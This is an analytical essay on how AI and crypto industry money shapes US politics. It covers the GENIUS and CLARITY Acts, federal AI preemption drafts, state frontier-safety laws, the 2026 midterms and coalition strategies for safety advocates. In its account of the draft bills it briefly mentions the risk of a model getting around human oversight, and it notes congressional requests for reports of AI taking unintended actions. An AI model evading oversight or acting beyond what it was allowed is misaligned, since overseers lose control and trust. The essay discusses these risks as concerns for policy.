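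Fairshake did better in primaries, where Kalla and Broockman expected politicians to be most afraid of outside money. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. One was Christian Menefee of Houston, who defeated Representative Al Green. Green had voted against both GENIUS and CLARITY, and Protect Progress had spent more than $1.5 million for Menefee by April, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Redistricting had already removed Green from his old seat, so the ads were not his only disadvantage.

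Attacking candidates can also leave the industry with new opponents in office. Crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, but she won the primary and then the seat in November.

### Did hedging protect crypto from a change of party?

Crypto policy still depended on which party was in power, even though the industry funded both. The SEC policed the industry aggressively under President Biden and became much friendlier under President Trump, who appointed a former industry adviser to lead it. The industry's allies in both parties in Congress did not prevent the enforcement under Biden or cause the shift under Trump. This is one reason the industry wanted a statute, which a new president can't revoke.

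The crypto industry got the GENIUS Act enacted. The law will be hard to repeal, and the 102 House Democrats who voted for it have little reason to try. The same coalition did not do this for the CLARITY Act, although Fairshake had plenty of money left and was still best known for defeating Sherrod Brown in 2024.

The dates only partly support the view that Fairshake won GENIUS while politicians believed its threat and lost CLARITY when they stopped. Senate Democrats blocked CLARITY seven weeks before Brown won, so his win cannot have emboldened them. They had also blocked GENIUS in May 2025, only six months after his defeat, until they got changes. The threat may have helped persuade Democrats to negotiate, but it never made them accept whatever the industry wanted.

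The industry's closeness to Trump probably did more damage. Crypto companies and executives gave $74 million to Trump's PACs in the 2026 cycle, by White's count, and Ferguson and colleagues estimate that crypto money favored Republicans by about two to one. Democrats then held up CLARITY partly over the Trump family's crypto income. A donor can fund friendly Democrats and still lose the party's support if voters associate the donor with a president the party opposes. AI donors face a similar risk, since their largest gifts to any politician also went to Trump.

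CLARITY will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027, according to *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026). Lang and Price expect Democrats to investigate the industry, particularly its ties to Trump. But two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027, according to *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026). If their party passes one, its terms will be a better measure of how much the industry's Democratic allies help it than the votes those allies cast under Republican leaders.

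### How AI differs from crypto

Few voters follow which agency regulates a crypto token, so supporting the industry did most politicians little harm in 2025. But some progressive candidates in 2026 primaries successfully attacked opponents over their crypto ties. Voters pay more attention to AI, and the votes against data centers show that opposing it can win elections, so the same strategy will probably achieve less for AI donors.

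**Organized opposition.** Crypto's strongest opponents were banks, which have branches and lobbyists almost everywhere. GENIUS appeared to ban interest on stablecoins, and Ferguson and colleagues say this helped persuade banks not to fight it hard. The dispute over stablecoin returns reopened under CLARITY, and Fortune (2026) reported that Coinbase and the banks were at odds over it by January 2026. AI developers face no single rival industry like the banks, but they do face the safety network, which has already spent $15 million defending a candidate the developers attacked. Porter and Brown had no comparable group behind them in 2024.

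Crypto companies needed a law, because without one they depended on whoever ran the SEC. AI companies are mostly content with the lack of federal rules and want Congress to stop the states from writing their own. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed it, but the Senate, which had passed the GENIUS Act by a wide margin weeks earlier, removed it after members of both parties opposed it.

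The moratorium was defeated before Leading the Future existed, so its defeat did not test the effect of the group's money. The results more likely differed because GENIUS created rules that Democrats could bargain to tighten, while the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them. A preemption bill that includes real duties for developers would be more like GENIUS, and Democrats might support it in return for stricter terms. AI companies would then have a single national standard, though not necessarily a light-touch one.

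## AI laws and orders under Republican and Democratic control

Federal AI rules, like federal crypto rules, have changed with the presidency. President Trump revoked the government's main AI order on the day he took office in January 2025. Congress has put no binding safety duties on AI developers under either party. The strictest state laws come from states that Democrats run. Democrats have not controlled both chambers of Congress since the weeks after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the first real test of a Democratic Congress on AI starts in January 2027.

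### Executive orders under Biden and Trump

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the finished model from theft, and what its safety tests had found. Because Congress had passed no law on the subject, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents demand information from companies. The order did not let the government delay or block a model.

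Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order and did so on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo any actions under it that hindered American dominance in AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had endorsed Trump in July 2024 and named Biden's AI policy among their reasons, a year before they funded a network that gives to both parties. They got the policy they wanted when Trump won, but the Republican platform had already promised the repeal, so their support probably did not cause it.

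The revocation changed less in practice than on paper. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed making the companies' reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. The department's institute for testing advanced models survived under a new name. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of her party's leading voices on AI in the House, still calls it the government's main AI testing office.

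Trump also moved partway back toward Biden's approach to testing. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most capable models companies build, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The main difference between the two presidents' testing policies is now that companies may refuse to take part under Trump's.

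The Trump and Biden administrations differ much more on state laws. Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. Biden issued nothing similar. A Democratic president could revoke the order and, just as easily, drop the lawsuits.

### Preemption under a Republican Congress

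In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. No Democrat voted for the bill. The vote is a poor measure of Republican support for the ban, because the bill also covered taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted against it.

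In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money, so that states would lose funds if they regulated AI. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, another Republican, negotiated a shorter five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with all 47 Democrats and every Republican except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting for removal.

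The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the deal had collapsed. But a few Republicans who objected to overriding their states were enough to put the whole budget bill at risk, because every Democrat opposed it and Republicans could lose only three senators and still pass it. Trahan writes that the White House then tried to put the ban into a defense bill and issued the December order when that failed too.

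The next attempt at preemption offered something in return. On June 4, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led it with Trahan. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined them.

For three years, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI. Roll Call describes a document from Trahan's office that lists the affected laws. California would lose a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Federal standards, which state attorneys general could enforce, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and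 Illinois.

The draft's duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each would have to publish a safety framework explaining whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover how the company protects unreleased models, responds to serious incidents, and manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

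The draft would have allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, so a company that broke the rules for 30 days could have owed $30 million. California's frontier law, the best-known law the draft would have replaced, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The draft would have limited what states could add, but its penalties were stricter than California's.

Most of the criticism came from the Democratic side. On the day of the release, the House Democrats' commission on AI said it couldn't support the draft. Its leaders were Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, one of the industry-friendly Democrats who backed crypto legislation. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the preemption clause, as did the civil liberties group ACLU and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*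 (2026).

Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Democratic arm of the safety network, objected that the draft would stop states from adding their own rules on AI development to whatever Congress requires, as current law allows. His group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also rejected its override of state rules.

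Members of both parties supported the draft, but neither party's leadership did. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supports preemption but said he would look to the House Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill instead of to Obernolte.

In July they moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte sponsored it, with five original cosponsors, including Franklin and Trahan. The bill would require model cards (public descriptions of a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would set uniform national standards on these subjects to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for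 advanced AI*, 2026).

It also bases coverage on how much a company invests in AI research, while the June draft used revenue. A revenue test would not cover a lab that spends billions on research before it has anything to sell.

| | Moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Ban on enforcing most of them for ten years | Three-year override of laws on model development | Uniform national standards on audits, incidents and catastrophic risk |
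| Federal duties on developers | None | Public safety frameworks, fines of up to $1 million a day | Model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports |
| Who proposed it | Republicans, in a budget bill | Three Republicans and three Democrats | Obernolte (R), with cosponsors from both parties |
| Result | House passed it, Senate removed it 99–1 | Discussion draft | Introduced in the House |

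All three proposals date from the same Republican Congress, yet in about a year their terms went from no federal duties to independent audits. Many changes of party control have produced smaller shifts. In the meantime, states had passed frontier laws, voters had grown more worried, and two preemption attempts that offered nothing in exchange had failed. The industry's donations cannot explain the direction of the change, since the terms became stricter while the industry was donating.

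Congress can pass narrow AI laws when almost nobody objects. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, but it puts no safety duties on companies that develop models.

### What states passed

The privacy lawyer David Stauss said that several Republican-controlled states had passed AI laws in the past two years but that Democratic-controlled states had gone further (quoted in Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Bills on the safety of frontier models and bills on automated decisions about people's jobs, loans or housing allow a closer comparison, because legislators in several states tried similar versions.

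| Bill | Who ran the state | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier model safety* | | |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Democrats | Governor Newsom (D) vetoed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Democrats | Newsom signed it |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Democrats | Governor Hochul (D) signed it in exchange for weaker terms |
| Illinois audit law, 2026 | Democrats | Became law |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Republicans | Died after a White House letter |
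| *Automated decisions* | | |
| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 | Democrats | Governor Polis (D) signed it, then legislators delayed it |
| Connecticut SB 2, 2024 | Democrats | Governor Lamont (D) opposed it, and the House never voted |
| Virginia HB 2094, 2025 | Democratic legislature, Republican governor | Governor Youngkin (R) vetoed it |
| Texas HB 149, 2025 | Republicans | Governor Abbott (R) signed a much narrower version |

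California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from AI companies and investors, and from some Democrats in Congress. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. SB 53 uses the 10²⁶-operation threshold from Biden's order to define a frontier model, so a version of the federal rule that Trump revoked in January 2025 took effect again in the most populous state a year later.

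The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The version Governor Hochul accepted dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

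Illinois went beyond both with the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies, Trahan writes. She adds that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. States that began with disclosure rules are therefore adding to them.

Colorado passed a law requiring companies that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it but urged legislators to change it, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it. Texas legislators began with a similar draft, but the law that Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed instead bans a few deliberate misuses, such as building a system intended to encourage self-harm. Most of its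 other provisions apply to state agencies.

Utah's HB 286 is the closest a Republican-run state came to a frontier safety law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed making the largest developers publish safety and child-protection plans. In February 2026 the White House wrote to legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the session ended without it passing. Stauss said the Trump administration had also played a role in killing bills in Florida.

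### Party, industry pressure or the White House

Party appears to be the best predictor of whether a state has a frontier safety law, though there are too few laws to be sure. In 2026 Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in 16 states, and Republicans controlled both in 23. All three frontier laws that Trahan's office listed in June came from Democratic-run states, so 19% of those states had one and no Republican-run state did. If the three laws had been distributed at random among the 39 states, there would be about a 6% chance of all three being in Democratic-run states.

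Party does not explain why the same California governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed one in 2025, or why Democratic governors weakened or resisted bills in New York, Colorado and Connecticut. Industry pressure fits these cases better. Companies objected to all of those bills, and the versions that survived required less of them. But most of this happened before Leading the Future existed, including the SB 1047 veto, the Texas rewrite and most of the fight over Colorado's law. In those years companies mainly used lobbying, their technical expertise and warnings that firms would leave the state, the same advantages that Culpepper found managers had in Europe.

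The Democratic governors may instead have shared the companies' worries. Newsom and Polis both govern states with large technology industries, so they have reason to care about jobs and tax revenue regardless of donations. The public record does not show how much these concerns influenced them and how much pressure did.

Federal pressure best explains why Utah's AI bill failed. A Republican legislator wrote the bill and Republicans hold large majorities in the state, but it failed after the Trump White House objected. Illinois passed its audit law even after Trump's December order threatened states with lawsuits. The administration had much less influence there, because a letter from the president's staff sways legislators who need his goodwill or fear his supporters in a primary, and Illinois Democrats do neither.

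So the White House widened the gap between the parties. If Utah had passed its bill, the share of Republican-run states with a frontier law would have been 4% instead of zero, and the gap would have been 14 points instead of 19. Republican state legislators may be closer to Democratic ones on AI safety than one would guess from the laws. This helps AI donors while Trump is president, because one friendly administration can hold back two dozen states, but they could lose that protection when he leaves office. Stauss asked whether the administration would have the same power in 2027, after its party's losses.

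These nine bills set off well-known fights, and the list omits bills that died in committee with little attention. Leading the Future's state spending may have mattered most for lesser-known bills.

### What voters decided in November 2026

On the morning after the election, Democrats were on course for as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, Transformer editor Shakeel Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Bracy reports that Democrats also flipped governorships, attorney general posts and several state legislative chambers.

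Voters themselves have made law on data centers. Across 10 states, they decided 41 local ballot measures, and 40 went against the industry, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*. These measures bind builders now, whatever Congress does. Newton (2026) notes in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that companies can build in other states or countries instead. Still, Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-center capacity.

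How much voters cared about AI itself is less clear. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local races. Both can be right, since a voter can name several major factors and the poll asked about AI and data centers together. Someone angry about an electricity bill would give the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of advanced AI. The ballot measures were about buildings, power and water, so they are weak evidence that voters want independent audits of frontier models.

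Several winning candidates had promised to restrict data centers or regulate AI models. Annie Andrews, the new senator from South Carolina, and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, both ran on a moratorium on new data centers (Marwick, 2026, *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*). Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law as a state legislator, won a House seat there.

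Texas also shows how party control can change regulation without a new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce its 2025 AI law, and voters elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, to that office. He could bring or drop different cases than his Republican predecessor would have.

Technology companies lost about $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the vote, Smith reports, which suggests that investors did not expect AI regulation to be the same whichever party won. But the sharpest fall came on Thursday, a day after the result was clear, and investors were also worried that spending on AI would not pay off, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) links the fall to fears of a slower data-center buildout. The fall is therefore weaker evidence about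 frontier safety rules than the Jeffords switch in 2001 was about the policies investors had in mind then.

### What the new majority has promised

As of December 5, 2026, the new majority has enacted nothing because the new Congress does not meet until January. Committees can carry out some of its members' plans on their own, but others require a law.

| Promise | Who made it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
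| Question AI executives under oath | Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus | A committee decision |
| Protect consumers from data centers' energy costs | Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader | A law |
| Have independent experts test leading models | Lori Trahan | A law |
| Make clear when AI companies are liable for harm | Lori Trahan | A law |
| Create an agency to oversee AI | Abdul El-Sayed | A law and yearly funding |
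| Put electricity, water and secrecy rules in one data-center bill | Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat | A law |

Control of congressional committees matters because chairs can issue subpoenas. In October Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, and other senior Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI took unintended actions. As members of the minority, they could not compel answers, but from January Democratic chairs can. Frank Pallone, in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has promised a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech", and law firms in Washington have started hiring to handle the investigations, Bracy reports.

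Trahan's plans are the most detailed. She is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and let the government order a company to fix or pause a model if the company fails to deal with a catastrophic risk. The July bill already required audits and incident reports, but the power to pause models would be new, and would be the first federal authority to stop an AI developer from running its own product.

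Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that Democrats think the speed of AI development demands action but disagree on which action. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to curb the development of superintelligence and halt new data centers. Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the June draft, called the discussion so far "pretty populist". Irwin and colleagues expect the size of the victory to deepen these divisions, because many different types of Democrats won and the party has little consensus on AI.

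Lieu's commission planned to give House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries a common framework by the end of the year. Whether the framework covers preemption will matter a great deal, because the AFL-CIO, the ACLU and safety groups objected to that part of the June draft.

Some of the boldest ideas do not follow party lines. Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company, with voting shares and board seats. Days later, Trump told reporters that he planned to talk with AI companies about federal stakes in them, according to Roll Call. Even if Trump opposes mandatory safety rules, his willingness to consider part ownership makes him an unreliable defender of light-touch policy.

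### Getting past the president

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. The table uses Hashim's highest seat counts and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes in favor.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats at most | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 261 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 261 | 29 |
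| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

House Democrats have a large enough majority to pass a bill even if more than 40 of their members vote against it. The margin is tighter in the Senate. If five Democrats oppose a strict bill, its supporters need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto. Each Democratic senator the industry keeps on its side adds one to the number of Republicans the bill's supporters need.

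Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could add AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year. Republicans tried this with preemption but failed to get it into the defense bill. Democrats would control what goes in, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block the AI rules. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, partly because it left social media companies' legal protections in place, and Congress overrode him. Mills also thinks that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate".

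### Two views of the next Congress

Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027. It would hold developers to strict safety standards, require them to test their most powerful models and get them approved, and override fewer state laws. Democrats' large majorities would let them compromise less, and he thinks Republican senators will defy Trump more readily after such a defeat. He also expects politicians to fear the industry's super PACs less after the PACs' poor results. Hashim thinks Trump might sign because he hates losing and may replace the advisers who steered him. He expects AI companies that anticipate a Democratic president in 2029 to soften their opposition.

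Much of this is plausible, and the June 2026 order suggests that Trump's position can change. The weakest step is the assumption that he would sign what a friendlier Congress passed. Divided government has usually meant fewer major laws, and a president who hates losing could just as easily refuse to give Democrats a victory. Companies that soften their opposition may still ask for something in return, most likely a broader override of state laws. Even the narrow override in the June draft drew criticism within Trahan's party. Hashim himself says nothing is certain with Trump.

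Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, gives reasons for doubt. Starting in 2018, Congress spent about four years angrily questioning social media companies. Mark Zuckerberg testified, a whistleblower brought tens of thousands of pages of internal Meta documents, and a House antitrust panel produced a 450-page report and a package of bills. The result was a TikTok ban that nobody enforced. The country still has no comprehensive privacy law, and the Kids Online Safety Act has stalled since it was introduced four years ago.

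Newton blames this partly on the lack of a clear goal. Members of Congress treated bullying, privacy, propaganda and other social media issues as one problem, and never agreed on what "safe" meant. He sees the same risk with AI, where one hearing might jump from chatbots and teenagers to electricity prices to biological weapons. He is warning about mistakes that Democrats could still avoid, so his column does not directly contradict Hashim's forecast.

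AI regulation starts from a better position in one respect, because Trahan and Obernolte have a specific bill with supporters in both parties, aimed at the single problem of catastrophic risk from the largest developers. Schumer's record is discouraging, though. As majority leader in 2023, he held nine closed forums on AI with executives and researchers, and in May 2024 he and three other senators published a bipartisan plan for AI policy, but no law binding AI developers followed.

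If AI regulation follows the same path as social media regulation over the next two years, the rules will come from states and courts rather than Congress. Newton notes that juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico punished platforms for addictive design, and that state attorneys general won a settlement of roughly $17 billion from Meta, along with some of the time limits and notification curfews for teenagers that Congress never passed. State legislatures are already further along with AI than they were with social media in 2018. A donor who persuades both parties in Congress to pass no AI rules would still face state legislatures, state attorneys general and juries.

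## Which coalitions work for advocates of AI safety rules

People who want stronger AI safety rules have at least seven ways to compete with an industry that funds both parties. Lobbying research most strongly supports building alliances between very different kinds of organizations, and one such alliance helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Keeping that alliance united behind a new law is much harder, and several of the other strategies could split it.

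### Alliances between unlike groups

When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, unions, child-safety groups and religious conservatives all opposed it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to object. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

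A politician can dismiss one lobby as selfish, but not so easily when a union and a church ask for the same thing. The two also have members in different districts, so together they can reach more legislators. Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, tested whether this helps bills advance. He took 4,757 bills introduced in Congress from 2005 to 2014, recorded which groups publicly supported or opposed each one, and checked whether a committee had taken it up, the stage at which most bills die. He then compared the mix of groups on each side:

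net interest diversity = industries and causes among supporters − industries and causes among opponents

A bill scores 1 if twelve software companies support it and nobody opposes it, and 3 if a software company, a union and a church group support it.

The table applies his estimates to a bill that starts with a 20% chance of committee action and already has more supporters than opponents.

| Change | Effect on the bill's chance |
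|---|---|
| Ten more supporters from industries and causes already on its side | Falls by 2 points |
| Ten more supporters, each from a new industry or cause | Rises by 3.5 points |
| $26.75 million more in PAC gifts from the supporting interests | Rises by 1 point, which could easily be chance |

The sum in the last row is what ten PACs would spend if each gave the legal maximum to every member of Congress. So PAC money made almost no difference, and adding more supporters of the same kind seems to have slightly hurt a bill's chances. Lorenz's data can't prove cause and effect, because groups may prefer to join bills that already look likely to advance. The data also don't cover super PACs.

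In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz adds that diverse coalitions had more influence when no single party controlled both Congress and the White House. He thinks committee chairs have more reason during those periods to look for signs that a bill can win wide support. The divided periods in his data include 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and the president was a Republican, the same arrangement that begins in January 2027.

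He illustrates the idea with two Republican bills from 2017. The groups that opposed the party's health care bill were much more diverse than its supporters, and the bill failed. The groups that opposed its tax bill outnumbered the supporters but were less diverse, and the bill passed. Two well-known bills are weak evidence, and Republican senators were also more united on taxes than on health care, which could explain the different outcomes.

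Diverse alliances can also be difficult to maintain, because partners have to agree on a common position and each may annoy its own members by working with the others. In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Junk studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries. More diverse coalitions were more likely to get what they wanted on issues that drew many lobbyists, but did worse than uniform ones on issues that drew few. Junk argues that politicians worry more about narrow support when many groups are watching. AI now draws many lobbyists, so her result suggests that a broad alliance would work better on the main bills. A few experts may do better on an obscure point, such as how a bill defines a safety incident.

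Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied how coalitions influence federal agencies, which would have to write the details of any AI law. An agency must publish a draft rule and invite comments before finalizing it. Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software on about 350 rules from 2005 to 2015 to measure how much wording from jointly signed comments appeared in the final version. Coalitions of different kinds of organization, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had much more of their wording adopted. Coalitions that joined Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage, nor did coalitions with more business members or more resources.

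In *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (Niskanen Center, 2019), Dwidar suggests that different kinds of organizations pool useful information without partisan quarrels. If so, a safety group would probably gain more from working with a union or an insurer than from writing a joint letter with think tanks on the left and right. An agency can finish a rule without Republican votes, but an AI bill needs at least four Republican senators, so advocates lobbying Congress still need partners whom Republicans trust.

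Alliances can also make up for a lack of money. Phinney (2017) argues in *Strange Bedfellows* that advocates for the poor gained influence before the 1996 welfare reform by working with diverse partners, which let them pool different kinds of resources. This example covers only one law, and most advocates for the poor still disliked the bill Congress passed.

The bigger problem for AI safety advocates is that their allies agree on which bills to stop but not on which to pass. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Shared dislike is enough to stop a bill, but to pass one, unions, parents' groups and churches would have to accept a text that leaves out much of what each wants. A bill limited to audits and incident reports would be easier for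 them to accept than a 269-page package, but it would also give them less reason to work for it.

### What voters in each party want

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want the country to set safety guardrails for AI, and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A total as high as 91% limits how far the parties can differ. If 30% of the people polled were Republicans, and they made up all of the 9% who did not ask for guardrails, 70% of Republicans would still want them. The real figure is almost certainly higher, because some of the 9% must have been Democrats or independents.

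But "guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban on new models. Someone who supports the general idea may oppose it after hearing that it would slow the economy or help China, as the industry's ads would argue. A Republican senator can conclude from the result that voting for some AI rule is politically safe, but not which one.

Republican legislators also have to weigh their voters' views against the president's, as the failure of Utah's frontier safety bill showed. A legislator may fear one hostile post from the president more than a poll in which nearly everyone supports safety rules but few would change their vote over them.

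### Matching the industry's money

Lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them. In *Counteractive Lobbying*, Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) explain this as defense. In their theory, a group has no reason to lobby a friendly legislator until its opponents start trying to change her mind, and it then lobbies her to cancel out their effort. They tested the theory on the 1987 Senate fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court and concluded that groups lobbied friendly senators largely to counter the other side.

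If lobbyists visit friendly legislators to counter the other side's lobbying, safety advocates should concentrate on allies the industry is courting, such as Democrats who have received help from Think Big, and leave the industry's firm friends alone. This costs less than lobbying everyone, because advocates have to act only where the industry has acted. It protects existing votes but does not win new ones. Some scholars think lobbyists instead visit friends to supply research and draft amendments that busy offices have no time to write. In that case, a safety lobbyist's visit would not cancel out an industry lobbyist's, and both sides' allies would get more done.

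Election spending works similarly, because a rival network that defends politicians weakens the industry's threat to fund an opponent. Safety groups now have enough money to try this. By Gage's count, safety and populist super PACs had spent $44.4 million by November 6, compared with $27.9 million for those on the industry's side. Later filings put the industry network about $10 million higher, but its opponents still spent more in federal races. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that some of that money came late in the campaign.

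These groups have begun to make threats of their own. Guardrails Action told candidates in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, set out to defeat 11 candidates in 2026, and all 11 lost. The Democrats' strong year probably explains much of that record. But a politician deciding how to vote in 2027 may not take that into account, and Fairshake built its reputation on one such victory.

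Threats from progressive groups mostly worry Democrats, who have to win Democratic primaries. To protect a Republican who votes for audits, safety advocates need money that can help in a Republican primary and donors whom Republican voters don't distrust. The Republican arm of the Public First network is meant to provide both.

Advocates of AI safety rules may lose credibility if they rely on money from an AI company. Anthropic's role in funding the safety network already gave Alex Bores's rivals in New York a line of attack.

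A legislator also has reason to ask whether Anthropic wants rules that would hurt smaller companies more than Anthropic. Suppose an audit rule costs every large developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while one with $1 billion would spend 5%. The larger company might support the rule for safety, commercial advantage, or both. Its support is better evidence of concern for safety when the rule would hurt it as much as any competitor. A rule that let the government halt its newest model is one example.

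Nobody has measured how much the money hurts the safety network's credibility, and Bores's loss has other explanations. The network could reduce the risk by naming its donors and raising money from more sources. It has started to broaden its funding. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave its lead super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Naming its nonprofit's donors would also make its campaign for transparency more convincing.

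### Making AI a bigger issue

Companies do best on issues that voters ignore, as Culpepper found with takeover rules, so safety advocates should gain as voters pay more attention to AI. Joining the opponents of data centers is the quickest way to draw that attention, because people notice a construction site or a higher electricity bill much more easily than a risk inside an unreleased model.

This opposition reaches people who don't usually vote for regulation. Organizers from Make the Road Action, which campaigns for working-class and immigrant communities, describe their canvassing in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times). More than 77% of the voters they surveyed in a part of Pennsylvania that includes former Trump strongholds were worried about the growth of data centers. In Michigan's 7th District, Will Lawrence defeated a Republican incumbent who had voted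 to stop states from regulating AI. Lawrence campaigned on electricity bills, jobs and AI safety. The organizers chose these examples to make a case, and they surveyed only the places where they were campaigning.

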